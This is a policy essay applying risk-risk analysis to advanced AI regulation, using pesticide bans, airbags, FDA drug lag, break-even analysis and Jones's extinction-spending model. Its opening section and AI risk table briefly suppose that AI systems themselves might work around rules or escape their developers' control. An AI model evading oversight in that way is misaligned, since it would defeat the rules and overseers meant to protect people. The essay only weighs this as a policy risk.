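# Risk-Risk Analysis and Advanced AI: Deep Uncertainty, Irreversible Harm and Strategic Adversaries

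## How risk-risk analysis works and what it takes for granted

Risk-risk analysis is a way of judging a safety measure by comparing the risk it reduces with the risks it creates or increases. For example, a pesticide ban lowers the number of cancers from residues on fruit, but it may also make fruit more expensive, so that some people eat less of it and die younger of heart disease. An analyst estimates both effects, expresses them in one unit and checks whether the ban makes people safer overall. American economists and lawyers developed the method in the 1980s and 1990s, mostly for rules about food additives, drinking water, cars and workplace chemicals. Borsuk, Felgenhauer and Wiener's *Risk-Risk Analysis and SRM*, an essay on proposals to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, still describes it in much the same way, as "a framework for comparing how policy options change risks".

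Governments' choices about advanced artificial intelligence resemble the choice about the pesticide, because a rule that reduces one risk can increase another. Keeping a powerful AI model off the market might prevent a disaster, but it might also delay a cure or leave the lead to a less careful developer in another country. Risk-risk analysis is a natural method for both choices, but it is easier to apply to the pesticide. Pesticide deaths happen every year in numbers that epidemiologists can estimate, a government can lift a bad ban, and the chemical doesn't change in response to regulation. With advanced AI, experts dispute the odds of a disaster, some mistakes might be permanent, and misusers, rival companies and perhaps the AI systems themselves can work around a rule.

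### Origins

The idea behind risk-risk analysis is older than the method. Wiener (2020), in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, finds it in the story of Odysseus, who had to steer between two monsters while losing as few men as possible, and in Hippocrates's warning to doctors about the harm treatment can do. Its use in American regulation starts with the economist Lester Lave, whose *The Strategy of Social Regulation* (1981) separated direct from indirect trade-offs between risks.

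*On the Relevance of Risk-Risk Analysis to Policy Evaluation* (Arnold 1995), a consultant's draft for the US Environmental Protection Agency that does not state agency policy, distinguishes direct from indirect trade-offs. A direct trade-off arises from the choices of the people a rule affects. The Food and Drug Administration tried to ban the sweetener saccharin after a study in rats. The public objected and Congress required a health warning instead, presumably, Arnold thinks, because the dangers of obesity seemed greater than the danger of cancer. An indirect trade-off arises in the industries that supply what a rule requires. For example, cleaning up a toxic-waste site takes fuel and machinery, and some of the workers who produce them die on the job. In 1994 the economists W. Kip Viscusi and Richard Zeckhauser traced purchases from industry to industry and found that such deaths, valued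 at $5 million each, came to 3 or 4 per cent of total spending. The share was nearly 6 per cent in furniture making and below 0.1 per cent in finance.

Viscusi's article *Risk-Risk Analysis* came out in 1994 in an issue of the *Journal of Risk and Uncertainty* devoted to the subject. Part of the method's appeal was legal. Many US health and safety statutes did not allow, or did not require, regulators to weigh lives against dollars when setting a standard, so economists who thought a rule too expensive kept losing the argument. Comparing deaths with deaths avoided that obstacle. Some analysts also converted a rule's cost into deaths. They reasoned that because richer people live longer on average, the cost must shorten some lives, and they estimated the number of deaths by dividing the cost by the loss of income that causes one extra death. Arnold calls this health-health analysis.

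The vocabulary comes from Graham and Wiener, whose *Risk vs. Risk* (1995) combined a general framework with nine American case studies. John Graham was a risk analyst at Harvard who later ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations; Jonathan Wiener is a law professor at Duke University. In their terms, the target risk is the one a measure aims to reduce, and a countervailing risk is one that rises because of the measure. If the measure also reduces some other risk, later writers call that a co-benefit. Wiener's *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (1998), which compares regulators with doctors whose treatments injure patients, distinguishes countervailing risks from the deaths that follow from lost income. The distinction matters because showing that a substitute chemical poisons people takes quite different evidence from showing that a tax harms people by making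 them poorer.

### Four kinds of trade-off

Graham and Wiener sort countervailing risks by whether the new harm is of the same kind as the old one and whether it falls on the same people. *Solar Radiation Modification* (Felgenhauer, Bala and colleagues, 2022) presents this classification as a two-by-two table. The table below follows that format and uses examples from the wider literature.

| | Same kind of harm | Different kind of harm |
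|---|---|---|
| **Same people** | Risk offset: adults find childproof medicine caps so awkward that they leave them off, and children swallow the pills | Risk substitution: less chlorine in tap water means fewer cancers and more waterborne infections |
| **Different people** | Risk transfer: passenger airbags save adults and kill some children | Risk transformation: clearing a toxic-waste site lowers the neighbours' cancer risk and injures clean-up workers |

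A case's position in the table determines how much an analyst has to settle before subtracting one risk from the other. Subtraction is enough for the medicine caps, because the same children face the same poison either way. The water case needs an exchange rate between a cancer and an infection, though the difference between the two risks may be too large for the exact rate to matter much. A chapter in *Risk vs. Risk* concludes that the extra infections would probably overwhelm the benefit, according to *What's the Risk in Risk?*, Esty's 1996 review of the book.

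Airbags raise a question of fairness. US road-safety officials reported in 1997 that passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. Few parents would think the net gain of 132 lives settles the question. The waste site combines both difficulties and also shows how easily a countervailing risk can be overstated. Clean-up workers would have faced some danger in any other job, so only the difference in danger should be counted. Wiener makes this correction in his 1998 article and adds that some claims of trade-offs are "no doubt exaggerated".

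Once the analyst knows which kind of trade-off it is, she has to describe each risk before comparing them. Publications differ on which attributes to include, but Wiener's 2020 essay lists the probability of the harm, its severity, the population it affects, how uncertain it is, the kind of harm, its timing, and how fairly it is distributed. Any of these can change the verdict. In a surgical case from Lofstedt and Schlag's *Risk-risk tradeoffs* (2016), the deciding attribute was certainty. After the outbreak of mad cow disease, regulators in England feared that reusable tonsil instruments might pass its human form between patients, so they required single-use ones. The new instruments led to several hundred cases of excess bleeding and one death in under a year, and the regulators withdrew the rule. The bleeding was a demonstrated harm, while the infection was only a statistical possibility.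 In other cases, the risk of the substitute is less certain. Whipple's *Redistributing Risk* reports the observation that the leading alternatives to the pesticide EDB might be no safer, and that scientists had studied them less.

What the analyst then tries to maximise is simple to write down:

net risk reduction = fall in target risk + co-benefits − countervailing risks

Risk-risk analysis has two refinements. The first limits how far the analyst traces a rule's effects, since analysis takes time and each effect has effects of its own, which Graham and Wiener compare to ripples from a stone in a pond. The usual advice is to trace the next effect only if knowing about it could improve the decision enough to justify the study and the delay. The second is that the analyst can consider new options. Weakening an airbag saves some children but loses some adults. An airbag that adjusts its force,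 or a rule that children ride in the back seat, saves more of both. Graham and Wiener call such an improvement a risk-superior move.

### A pesticide and an AI model in the same table

In a hypothetical example, five million people eat fruit with pesticide residues that give each of them a 4 in a million chance per year of dying of cancer. A ban on the pesticide would prevent all 20 of the resulting expected deaths a year, but it would also raise the price of fruit. Three million of the same people would buy less fruit, and their poorer diet would add 4 in a million to each one's yearly chance of dying of heart disease, or 12 expected deaths a year. This is a risk substitution because the same people face a different kind of harm.

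| Pesticide ban (invented figures) | People affected | Change in yearly chance of death | Deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target risk: cancer from residues | 5 million | 4 in a million lower | 20 fewer |
| Countervailing risk: poorer diet | 3 million | 4 in a million higher | 12 more |
| Net | | | 8 fewer |

The ban passes, but if the diet deaths turned out to be 25 instead of 12, it would cause five more deaths a year than it prevented.

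The same columns apply if a government forbids a developer to release a powerful AI model to the public until outside testers have examined it.

| Restriction on an AI model | People affected | Change in yearly chance of death | Deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target risk: someone uses the model for a mass attack, or its developer loses control of it | Anything from a handful to everyone | Blank: no run of past cases to count, and forecasters disagree | Blank |
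| Countervailing risk: medicines and other benefits arrive later | Patients, in a number that depends on what the model would have helped to discover | Blank | Blank |
| Countervailing risk: misusers turn to a model outside the rule | As for the target risk | Blank: depends on what they choose to do | Blank |
| Countervailing risk: a less careful rival takes the lead | Anything from a handful to everyone | Blank: depends on what the rival chooses to do | Blank |
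| Net | | | Neither a size nor a sign |

The column for money would be fairly easy to fill in, since testers' wages and months of lost sales are ordinary quantities. Most of the rest is empty, for different reasons. Researchers might eventually fill in the row on medicines, at least roughly, by tracking what earlier models contributed to drug discovery, but the rows on misusers and rivals depend on decisions that people will make only after they have seen the rule.

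Solar radiation modification, the proposal to cool the earth by making the atmosphere reflect more sunlight, is also a technology that nobody has used at scale, and the research on its risks has gaps too. *Practical Paths to Risk-Risk Analysis of Solar Radiation Modification* (2025) develops a framework for comparing its methods, and Felgenhauer and colleagues leave a cell of their hazard table blank wherever they found no published research. For the physical effects, they can draw on climate models and on the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo, which put about 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere and cooled the planet by 0.3 to 0.5 °C over the next two years. They have nothing comparable for the risk that states fight over who controls how much sunlight is reflected, and they discuss it in words. The risks in the AI table resemble this risk of conflict far more than they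 resemble the physical effects.

### What the subtraction assumes

Taking 12 from 20 looks innocent. It rests on four assumptions, all of them reasonable for a pesticide.

One assumption is that somebody can estimate the probabilities. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) lists several technical meanings of "risk", including an unwanted event, its cause, its probability, and the statistical expectation of unwanted events. The pesticide table uses the last of these. Toxicologists do estimate probabilities. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts the average person's yearly chance of dying of cancer from the solvent dichloromethane at 0.0000041, or about four deaths a year for every million people exposed. The economist Frank Knight, writing in 1921, reserved the word "risk" for cases where the odds are known, like a draw from an urn in which 30 of the 100 balls are red.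 Where nobody knows the mixture, economists now speak of Knightian uncertainty. Deep uncertainty is worse, because the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes.

Even moderate uncertainty about one number can reverse the result of a risk-risk analysis. In a case Arnold describes, the US Office of Management and Budget reviewed proposed workplace limits on air contaminants that would have prevented 8 to 13 deaths a year at a cost of $163 million. The office assumed that every $7.5 million of cost causes one death through lost income, calculated that the limits would cause about 22 deaths, and suspended its review. Viscusi's own estimate, in press when Arnold wrote, was one death for every $30 million to $70 million. Ignoring any difference in the year of the dollars, that implies about two to five deaths, well below the number the limits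 would have prevented. This disagreement was over a single parameter in a field with decades of mortality statistics. With AI, people disagree even about how a disaster would happen, so it is unclear whether anyone can produce probabilities good enough to compare.

The subtraction also needs a common unit. Two values are commensurable if one scale can measure both. Deaths could serve as that scale, but counting them treats every death alike. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the 20 cancer victims were old and lost ten years of life each, and that the 12 people with poor diets were younger and lost twenty. The ban then saves 200 years of life and loses 240, even though it reduces the number of deaths. More facts about fruit cannot settle which count is the right one. Felgenhauer and colleagues accept that any such weighting is a value judgement, and hold that decision makers cannot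 avoid making one.

To compare different kinds of harm, or to weigh lives against costs, regulators mostly use money as the common scale, through the value of a statistical life. This is the amount they place on preventing one expected death, and they infer it from what people pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to eliminate a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life would be $10 million. Legal Planet's *Whose interests count and how much* (2022) notes that regulators use one figure for everybody, although the theory seems to imply a lower one for the poor, who can afford to pay less.

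A common scale makes large comparisons possible. The Congressional Research Service (2011), in *Environmental, Health, and Safety Tradeoffs*, describes how Graham and Tammy Tengs used one to compare 185 life-saving measures. Together the measures cost $21.4 billion a year and averted 56,700 early deaths. Graham and Tengs concluded that spending the same money only on the most efficient measures would save about twice as many people. But the value of a statistical life is based on small risks to separate individuals. We can learn very little from what someone would pay to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of their own death about what a society should give up to avoid a small chance of everyone dying together. The common unit is therefore least reliable when we ask whether the argument from slow drug approval also applies to delaying advanced AI, because that means weighing patients who wait longer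 for a medicine against a catastrophe.

Risk-risk analysis also assumes that mistakes can be corrected. If the pesticide ban turns out to cause 25 deaths a year, the agency can repeal it and the deaths stop. English regulators reversed their decision on tonsil instruments in this way, and carmakers corrected an earlier mistake with smarter airbags. The method tolerates rough numbers partly because experience improves them. Wiener is as committed to learning from experience as anyone in the field, but his 2020 essay makes an exception for dangers that could end civilisation. They are too rare to give regulators any practice and too destructive for anyone to wait and learn from, and he thinks they make the strongest case for precaution in advance. He would still weigh the risks of the precautions themselves, since a measure against one catastrophe could bring on another. For AI, a great deal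 depends on whether society can learn enough before a decision becomes irreversible, meaning that no one can undo it, or only at a prohibitive cost.

Finally, the table treats the hazard as something that does not react. Risk analysts have long allowed for people who do. The economist Sam Peltzman suggested in 1975 that drivers who wear seat belts drive faster, perhaps fast enough to kill more pedestrians and motorcyclists. These drivers are not trying to defeat the seat-belt law, and researchers can measure the effect and enter it as another countervailing risk. A strategic adversary, by contrast, observes a safeguard and changes its behaviour to get what it wants despite it. Someone who wants an AI model's help with an attack and is blocked by one service will look for another, or for a model that anyone can download. The probability in the top row of the table then depends on the rule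 itself and on how well its drafters foresaw the response. Economists call such a risk endogenous. Wiener's 2020 essay lists strategic behaviour, with terrorism as an example, among the dimensions that risk analysis has yet to incorporate. The drafters of an AI restriction cannot put a number in that row before the rule takes effect unless they can predict how misusers and rivals will respond.

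## The view that every option carries risk, so risks must be compared

A government that cannot fill in the AI table still has to decide whether to make the rule. Suppose an official refuses to weigh the restriction against its side effects because the numbers are guesswork. If she then lets the developer release the model, she acts as if the restriction would do more harm than it prevents, and if she imposes the restriction, she acts as if the opposite were true. Either way she has compared the risks, and nobody can check how she did it. This is the main argument for keeping risk-risk analysis when the hazard is AI. Inaction also harms people, and a rough written comparison is easier to correct than one that stays in an official's head.

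### Why a strict precautionary principle forbids everything

The best-known form of the argument comes from Cass Sunstein, an American law professor who later ran the White House office that reviews regulations. The precautionary principle holds that regulators should act against a possible danger before anyone has proved it. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) argues against the strong version, which calls for regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost high. Sunstein accepts weak versions, such as the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

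The strong version fails, he argues, because regulation creates possible risks too. A ban on nuclear power would probably increase the use of coal, which warms the climate. Strict testing of medicines keeps some useful drugs from patients as well as some dangerous ones. When the US government considered a tighter limit on arsenic in drinking water, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency worried that the expense would close local water companies and lead people to dig wells containing even more arsenic. A principle that forbids possible harm therefore forbids these measures. It also forbids doing nothing, since the original danger would remain, so it rules out every option.

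With AI, the strong precautionary principle would bar a developer from releasing an untested model, because someone might use it in an attack. It would also bar the government from blocking the release, because a patient might die waiting for a drug the model would have helped to find, or a less careful developer might take the lead.

Sunstein thinks psychology explains why people still feel that the principle tells them what to do. They mind losses more than missed gains, fear dangers that come easily to mind, and look at one part of a problem at a time. A released model that helped a terrorist would be front-page news, but newspapers wouldn't report on a patient who went without a treatment that nobody had invented.

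The argument is sound against the strong principle, but it proves less than some of its supporters think. A rule that gives priority to avoiding one kind of harm, such as human extinction, can still guide a choice as long as only one option carries that harm. Sunstein accepts a narrower principle for irreversible harm, and in *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context* he grants that people sometimes cannot assign probabilities, perhaps including in the case of AI. The argument also doesn't show that officials can compare risks well, only that they need to compare them.

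### Managing several risks at once

Wiener bases a programme for government on the same observation. Wiener thinks regulators tend to look at one danger at a time because of how governments organise them. An agency has one mission and often a narrow legal authority, and the people who bear the side effects seldom take part in its decisions. Sunstein (1996) gives an example in *Health-Health Tradeoffs*. Tighter safety rules make nuclear power more expensive, so utilities burn more coal, which causes acid rain. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission writes the safety rules, but the Environmental Protection Agency is responsible for acid rain.

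Wiener proposes considering all the important consequences of a measure, comparing them, and then looking for a risk-superior move. He and Graham also suggested a council of risk analysts that would look ahead for conflicts between agencies and settle them. Critics suspect that such analysis mostly turns up reasons not to regulate. Graham and Wiener answer that a full analysis counts co-benefits as carefully as countervailing harms. Wiener considers the dispute between regulation and markets beside the point, because either can go wrong by ignoring important effects.

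Scholars have begun to apply this approach to AI. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) treats a regulation as a kind of technology, with its own benefits and harms. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, argue that some AI policies would reduce risk without meaningfully slowing innovation, which would make them the risk-superior moves that Wiener recommends. Where such a policy exists, a government should adopt it first. The hard cases are restrictions that do slow innovation, where governments still have to compare the risks.

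### Break-even analysis of a billion-dollar rule

When told that nobody knows the numbers, defenders of the method usually turn to break-even analysis. Instead of estimating a rule's benefits, the analyst calculates how large they would have to be to justify the cost, then judges whether they are likely to be that large. For example, according to the newsletter Platypus Economics, Americans spend about $6 billion a year on airbags. If preventing one death is worth $10 million, airbags justify their cost by saving 600 people a year, and they save about 5,000.

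Now take an AI safety rule that costs $1 billion a year:

$1 billion ÷ $10 million per death = 100 deaths

To break even, the rule must prevent 100 expected deaths a year. Those deaths would come from a rare disaster, so the rule must lower the yearly probability of the disaster by 100 divided by the number of people it would kill.

| Deaths if the disaster happens | Cut in yearly chance needed to justify $1 billion a year |
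|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 340 million (everyone in the United States) | About 1 in 3.4 million |

Suppose the danger is an attack that kills a million people. Someone who puts its yearly chance at 1 in 1,000 should support the rule if it removes a tenth of the danger. Someone who puts the chance at 1 in 100,000 should oppose the rule even if it removes all of the danger, unless it has other benefits. The two don't need to agree on the exact probability, only on whether it is far enough above 1 in 10,000 to justify the rule.

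The threshold depends on how the analyst values the billion dollars. *Important question*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), an American group that campaigns against regulation, converts a rule's cost into deaths through lost income. At the rates in Arnold's account of the workplace-air dispute, and ignoring changes in the value of the dollar, $1 billion causes about 133 deaths if every $7.5 million causes one death, and between 14 and 33 at Viscusi's rates. The threshold could therefore be somewhat higher than 100 or much lower.

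Sometimes the threshold falls in the middle of the plausible range and does not settle the question. The arsenic limit would have cost a little over $200 million a year, so if a life is valued at $10 million, it had to save about 20 people a year to justify its cost. Estimates of the number it would save ranged from 5 to 112.

Daniel Farber, a law professor at Berkeley, has a more general doubt about break-even analysis. US agencies use the method widely, and Sunstein would let it decide almost every case where officials cannot fully count the costs and benefits. Farber's *Breaking Bad?* (2014) argues that this trusts the method too much. Officials must give a highest and lowest plausible figure, but if they can't produce a best guess, there is little reason to trust their bounds. They also tend to dismiss rare disasters. For example, they failed to foresee that hijackers would use airliners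 as weapons, or that a tsunami would cause a nuclear meltdown. They may also ask whether the harm will *probably* exceed the threshold, which is the wrong question for a rare catastrophe. The AI rule would prevent no deaths in most years, but it could still be worth having if it prevents a million deaths once in a thousand years, an average of 1,000 a year.

Two further difficulties are particular to AI. The first is that break-even analysis can solve for only one unknown at a time. The calculation above treats the $1 billion as the rule's only cost. If the rule also delayed medicines and caused 60 deaths a year, it would have to prevent 160. If half the misusers it blocked found another model, it would need to be twice as effective against the rest. The AI table has four rows of blanks, and someone would have to fill in all but one before break-even analysis could supply the last.

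The second difficulty, in the bottom row, is that nobody can tell whether a testing rule lowers the yearly chance of extinction by 1 in 3.4 million or raises it by the same amount by helping a careless rival. If regulators accept the rule because a cut of that size is conceivable, they would have to accept the opposite rule on the same ground, which is Sunstein's paralysis in numerical form. Break-even analysis is most useful for medium-sized AI disasters, where the required cut in probability is large enough for people to have evidence about it.

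### How much to spend against extinction

The economist Charles Jones makes the most direct attempt to apply the ordinary value of a life to existential risk in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from Covid-19. The United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP, mostly in lost economic activity, in response to a disease with a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. Many experts put the catastrophic risk from AI at least that high, so similar spending might be reasonable. Jones doesn't press the comparison, because the pandemic was short and he sees little reason to think that 4 per cent was the right amount.

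His second calculation values a statistical life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than a year's GDP per head, about $85,000. If the danger will arrive within 10 to 20 years, this amounts to roughly 5 to 10 per cent of income a year, before allowing for the chance that the spending doesn't work. A 1 per cent risk is a cautious assumption for the field. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median answer was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question.

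The model adds that allowance. A representative person divides income between consumption and safety for ten years, and then humanity either survives or doesn't. More safety spending lowers the chance of extinction, with diminishing returns, and some of the risk is beyond the reach of any spending. The baseline inputs are:

- a 1 per cent chance of extinction if nobody spends anything;
- half of that risk removable in principle;
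- half of the removable part eliminated by spending one full year's GDP;
- a life worth $10 million, or about 180 years of average consumption;
- no value at all on future generations.

With these inputs, the best amount to spend on safety is 15.8 per cent of GDP a year. Varying one input at a time changes this figure substantially.

| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
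| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Extinction risk of 0.5%, or a life worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% |
| Extinction risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| One future generation counts, equal in size to the present one | 29.5% |

Jones then ran 10 million simulations, drawing the inputs at random from wide ranges. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1 per cent. It was at least 1 per cent in 65.1 per cent of the runs, so he argues that spending on that scale makes sense in most scenarios. It was exactly zero in 33.1 per cent.

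Very few runs landed in between because spending is worthwhile only if the product of the extinction risk, the removable share, the effectiveness of spending and the value of a life exceeds a threshold. The baseline product is about three times that threshold. Cutting either the removable share or the effectiveness of spending to a fifth of its baseline value reduces optimal spending to zero, and so does an extinction risk of 0.1 per cent. Regulators have used the value of a life for decades, but evidence on effectiveness is very thin. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, report that how well legal and policy measures would prevent an AI catastrophe remains uncertain. Lacking better evidence, Jones gives every effectiveness value from 0 to 99 per cent an equal chance. The 65.1 per cent is therefore a share of runs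 based on his assumptions, not the probability that the spending is justified.

The model also seems to contain an accounting mistake, at least in its March 2025 version. In the baseline, spending 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years lowers the risk of extinction from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. By Jones's own rule of thumb, a cut of a third of a percentage point is worth about $33,000 a person, or $3,300 a year over the decade. That is about 4 per cent of GDP per head, yet people in the model pay almost four times as much. This is probably because the model measures the value of a life in years of consumption but counts ten years of safety spending as one. With the cost counted in full, even the first dollar spent in the baseline case would return well under a dollar of benefit. The simulations use the same equation, so their spending shares are probably too high as well.

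Large spending can still be justified, but the case now depends almost entirely on how effective the spending is. Spending 1 per cent of GDP a year for ten years costs about $8,500 a person. If a life is valued at $10 million, the spending breaks even if it lowers the chance of extinction by 0.085 percentage points, roughly a twelfth of a 1 per cent risk. The first few billion dollars might well achieve more than the baseline assumes, since they would pay for the most obvious precautions, but nobody has measured their effect.

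Jones isn't predicting disaster. Stanford GSB (2026), his business school, quotes him as saying that even at a 1 per cent probability "we're willing to take actions that are economically large and meaningful." Platypus Economics disclosed in September 2026 that he is on leave from Stanford and working at Anthropic, a leading AI developer, and that he wrote this paper and an earlier one on AI before the move.

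### From a 1-in-100,000 risk to the death of everyone

The $10 million figure comes from what people pay to avoid tiny risks to themselves. Whether it can measure the loss of everyone depends partly on the size of the risk. If there is a 1-in-100,000 chance that AI kills everybody, each person faces a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying. Someone who cares only about her own survival should pay $100 to remove that risk, just as she would for a car that made her safer by the same amount. So for small risks, the figure measures the selfish part of the loss quite well.

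Valuing risk at a constant rate stops working as the risk grows. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000, which most people could pay only over many years, and avoiding certain death is worth $10 million, which hardly anyone has. For all 340 million Americans the total would be $3,400 trillion, more than a century of the country's output. The same problem appears in Jones's paper. It includes a simplified formula, which assumes that spending doesn't make people noticeably poorer and that the returns to safety spending diminish more slowly than in the full model. In the baseline case, the formula puts the best level of safety spending at 40 per cent of GDP, while the full model puts it at 15.8 per cent. At half the risk the two answers are much closer, about 10 and 8.3 per cent.

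The figure also leaves things out. Sunstein noted in 1996 that people care about more than the expected number of deaths. They give extra weight to risks that are dreaded, involuntary or potentially catastrophic, and to risks that fall on future generations. Extinction has all of these features, and it also leaves no survivors to rebuild. How much weight the future should get is a moral question, and that weight can matter more than every other factor in the comparison. Shulman and Thornley note in a chapter on government policy towards catastrophes that one common argument from the interests of future people would justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation, which a democratic government could not impose. They think governments should rely on standard cost-benefit analysis, which already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes than governments do now.

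For cuts in risk well below 1 per cent, the figure seems best used as a reasonable minimum for what preventing extinction is worth to the people now alive. Because it can't give the full value, it may not be enough to justify a restriction that causes deaths as well as costing money. Jones's model leaves out such deaths, since safety spending in it never slows AI down and so never delays a medicine. An earlier paper of his, which weighs faster growth against the risk of extinction, finds that people might accept a fairly large risk if AI also helped them live longer.

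## The view that delay has a death toll: drug lag and the timing of superintelligence

Doctors and economists have argued for half a century about drug lag, the delay in getting a useful drug to patients while it awaits approval, and the harm this causes. Jones's spending model leaves out deaths of this kind. In 2026 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that delaying superintelligence, meaning AI that would far outperform people at nearly everything, could also cause deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence could cure most of the diseases that kill them. If he is right, up to 62 million people could die because of a year's delay.

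### Two ways for a drug regulator to be wrong

A drug regulator can approve a drug that harms people, or it can delay or reject one that would have saved lives. Both mistakes kill people, but usually only the victims of a bad approval can be identified.

The best-known bad approval is thalidomide, a sedative that European countries allowed in the late 1950s. Thousands of women who took it while pregnant gave birth to babies with deformed limbs, and parents and doctors could connect each injured child with the pill. By contrast, if a woman dies of a heart attack in 1975 and a drug that might have saved her reaches the market in 1981, her family blames heart disease. Nobody can say whether the drug would have saved her, so she is counted only in a statistical estimate, if at all. An official who approves the next thalidomide may lose her job, while one who delays a heart drug will probably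 never hear about the people who died waiting for it. Officials therefore have a reason to prefer delay even when delay kills more people.

This argument about incentives doesn't show that regulators are too slow. The evidence on that comes mostly from one American law. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was effective as well as safe. It also removed the 180-day limit on the agency's review and gave the agency control over tests on people. Senators had been holding hearings on overpriced, ineffective drugs since 1959, but the law probably passed because of thalidomide.

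The thalidomide scandal and the 1962 law are less closely connected than they appear. Regulation (2024) points out that the FDA had never rejected thalidomide and was still reviewing it when the injuries came to light. Some experts think the agency would probably have approved the drug even under the 1962 law. The FDA could already block unsafe drugs, and requiring proof that a sedative works does not protect an unborn child. Critics conclude that Americans accepted slower approval without getting much protection against another thalidomide. That goes a little too far, because the law did address the way companies had been giving thalidomide to American doctors for experiments with very little supervision.

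### Measuring the lag

William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, compared the United States with Britain, which had similar standards of medicine and developed many drugs of its own but had more permissive rules. Wardell (1973), in *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain*, found that nearly four times as many new drugs became available only in Britain as only in the United States between 1962 and 1971. His team later extended the count to March 1979 in nine areas of medicine, and Regulation's *Rx* (1979) gives the ratio as three or four to one. By the time of *The drug lag*, an update for 1977 to 1987, the gap had narrowed to 70 drugs available only in Britain and 54 only in the United States. American patients still waited 1.9 years longer on average, with an extra wait of 5.1 years for respiratory drugs and 0.8 years for drugs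 against infections.

These figures measure access to drugs, not health. Britain seems to have lost little by letting in ineffective drugs, but its patients suffered more poisoning from new drugs because more of them were on sale. Regulators are also not responsible for every late launch, because companies often launch first in countries where prices are higher.

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), Sam Peltzman, the economist behind the seat-belt argument, tried to estimate what the 1962 law had cost consumers. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (single-formula drugs that nobody had sold before) a year in the United States from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how much of the fall would have happened without the law, Peltzman assumed that companies want a certain number of formulas on the market, depending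 on how many prescriptions doctors write and how much people spend on doctors, and that each year they close part of the gap between that number and the formulas they already have. He fitted this model to the years 1948 to 1962, and it accounted for 80 per cent of the variation, including a slump from 63 new drugs in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Projected forward, the model gave 41 drugs a year, about 25 more than companies actually introduced, so Peltzman attributed the whole fall to the law.

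Losing 25 drugs a year would do harm only if some of them were effective, so Peltzman compared the money consumers saved by not buying ineffective drugs with the benefit they lost because effective ones never appeared. The lost benefit was much larger, and the net effect was like a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on all drug purchases. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a profile of Peltzman in a libertarian magazine, put the net cost at $300 million to $400 million a year and described it as preventable sickness and death. But Peltzman did not count deaths in the 1973 article. He inferred the value of drugs mainly from the quantities people bought and the prices they paid, and he left drug safety to a separate study.

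Milton Friedman publicised the findings in *Newsweek*, but a 1977 essay in the Cato Institute's archive describes their reception among policy specialists as "exceedingly chilly". The main objection was that the industry had already made the easy discoveries in the 1940s and 1950s, so new drugs would have become rarer under any law. Peltzman's projection can't rule this out, because it extends a pattern from only 15 yearly observations eight years ahead. His comparison with Britain is better evidence. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960 and 1961, but only 0.52 times as many from 1966 to 1971. A worldwide shortage of ideas should have affected both countries. Nor were the missing drugs all trivial, since new drugs' share of American prescription-drug sales fell at least as steeply as their number, from 20 per cent in 1957–61 to 5.5 per cent in 1967–71.

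Estimates of deaths are much less secure. Econlib reports Wardell's calculation that more than 3,700 Americans may have died from taking more dangerous sleeping pills because the sleeping drug nitrazepam reached the United States five years after Britain. The figure depends on how many patients would have switched to nitrazepam and how many deaths that would have prevented, and nobody observed either number.

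Critics of the FDA most often cite beta-blockers, which slow the heart. British doctors could prescribe several of them years before American doctors could, and critics repeat an estimate, credited to Wardell, that one of them, practolol, would have saved 10,000 American heart attack patients a year. But in the mid-1970s doctors found that practolol seriously damaged some patients' eyes, and Britain withdrew it from general use. Much stronger evidence for beta-blockers came in 1981, when a Norwegian trial found that a different one, timolol, cut deaths after a heart attack by more than a third. The FDA approved timolol for that use within the year. The delay's death toll is in the tens of thousands if the agency should have acted on the first promising trials, in the mid-1970s, but very small if it was right to wait for the Norwegian trial.

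There is good evidence that the 1962 law kept useful drugs from American patients, but no reliable estimate of how many died as a result. Faster approval has the clearest benefits when a disease is spreading quickly and a product is ready. The economics paper *Peltzman Revisited* attributes "unprecedented net benefits" to the accelerated approval of Covid-19 vaccines in 2020.

### How strict should the standard be?

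The right standard for approving a drug depends on the disease, so it may be a mistake to ask whether regulators are too slow in general. Suppose companies test 100 drugs that work and 100 that don't. Under a strict standard, 2.5 per cent of the useless drugs pass by chance and about 10 of the working drugs fail by chance. If the regulator relaxes the standard so that 25 per cent of the useless drugs pass, fewer than one working drug fails with the same number of patients in each trial. The relaxed standard therefore approves between nine and ten more working drugs and 22 or 23 more useless ones. It is the better standard if missing a working drug does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as approving a useless one.

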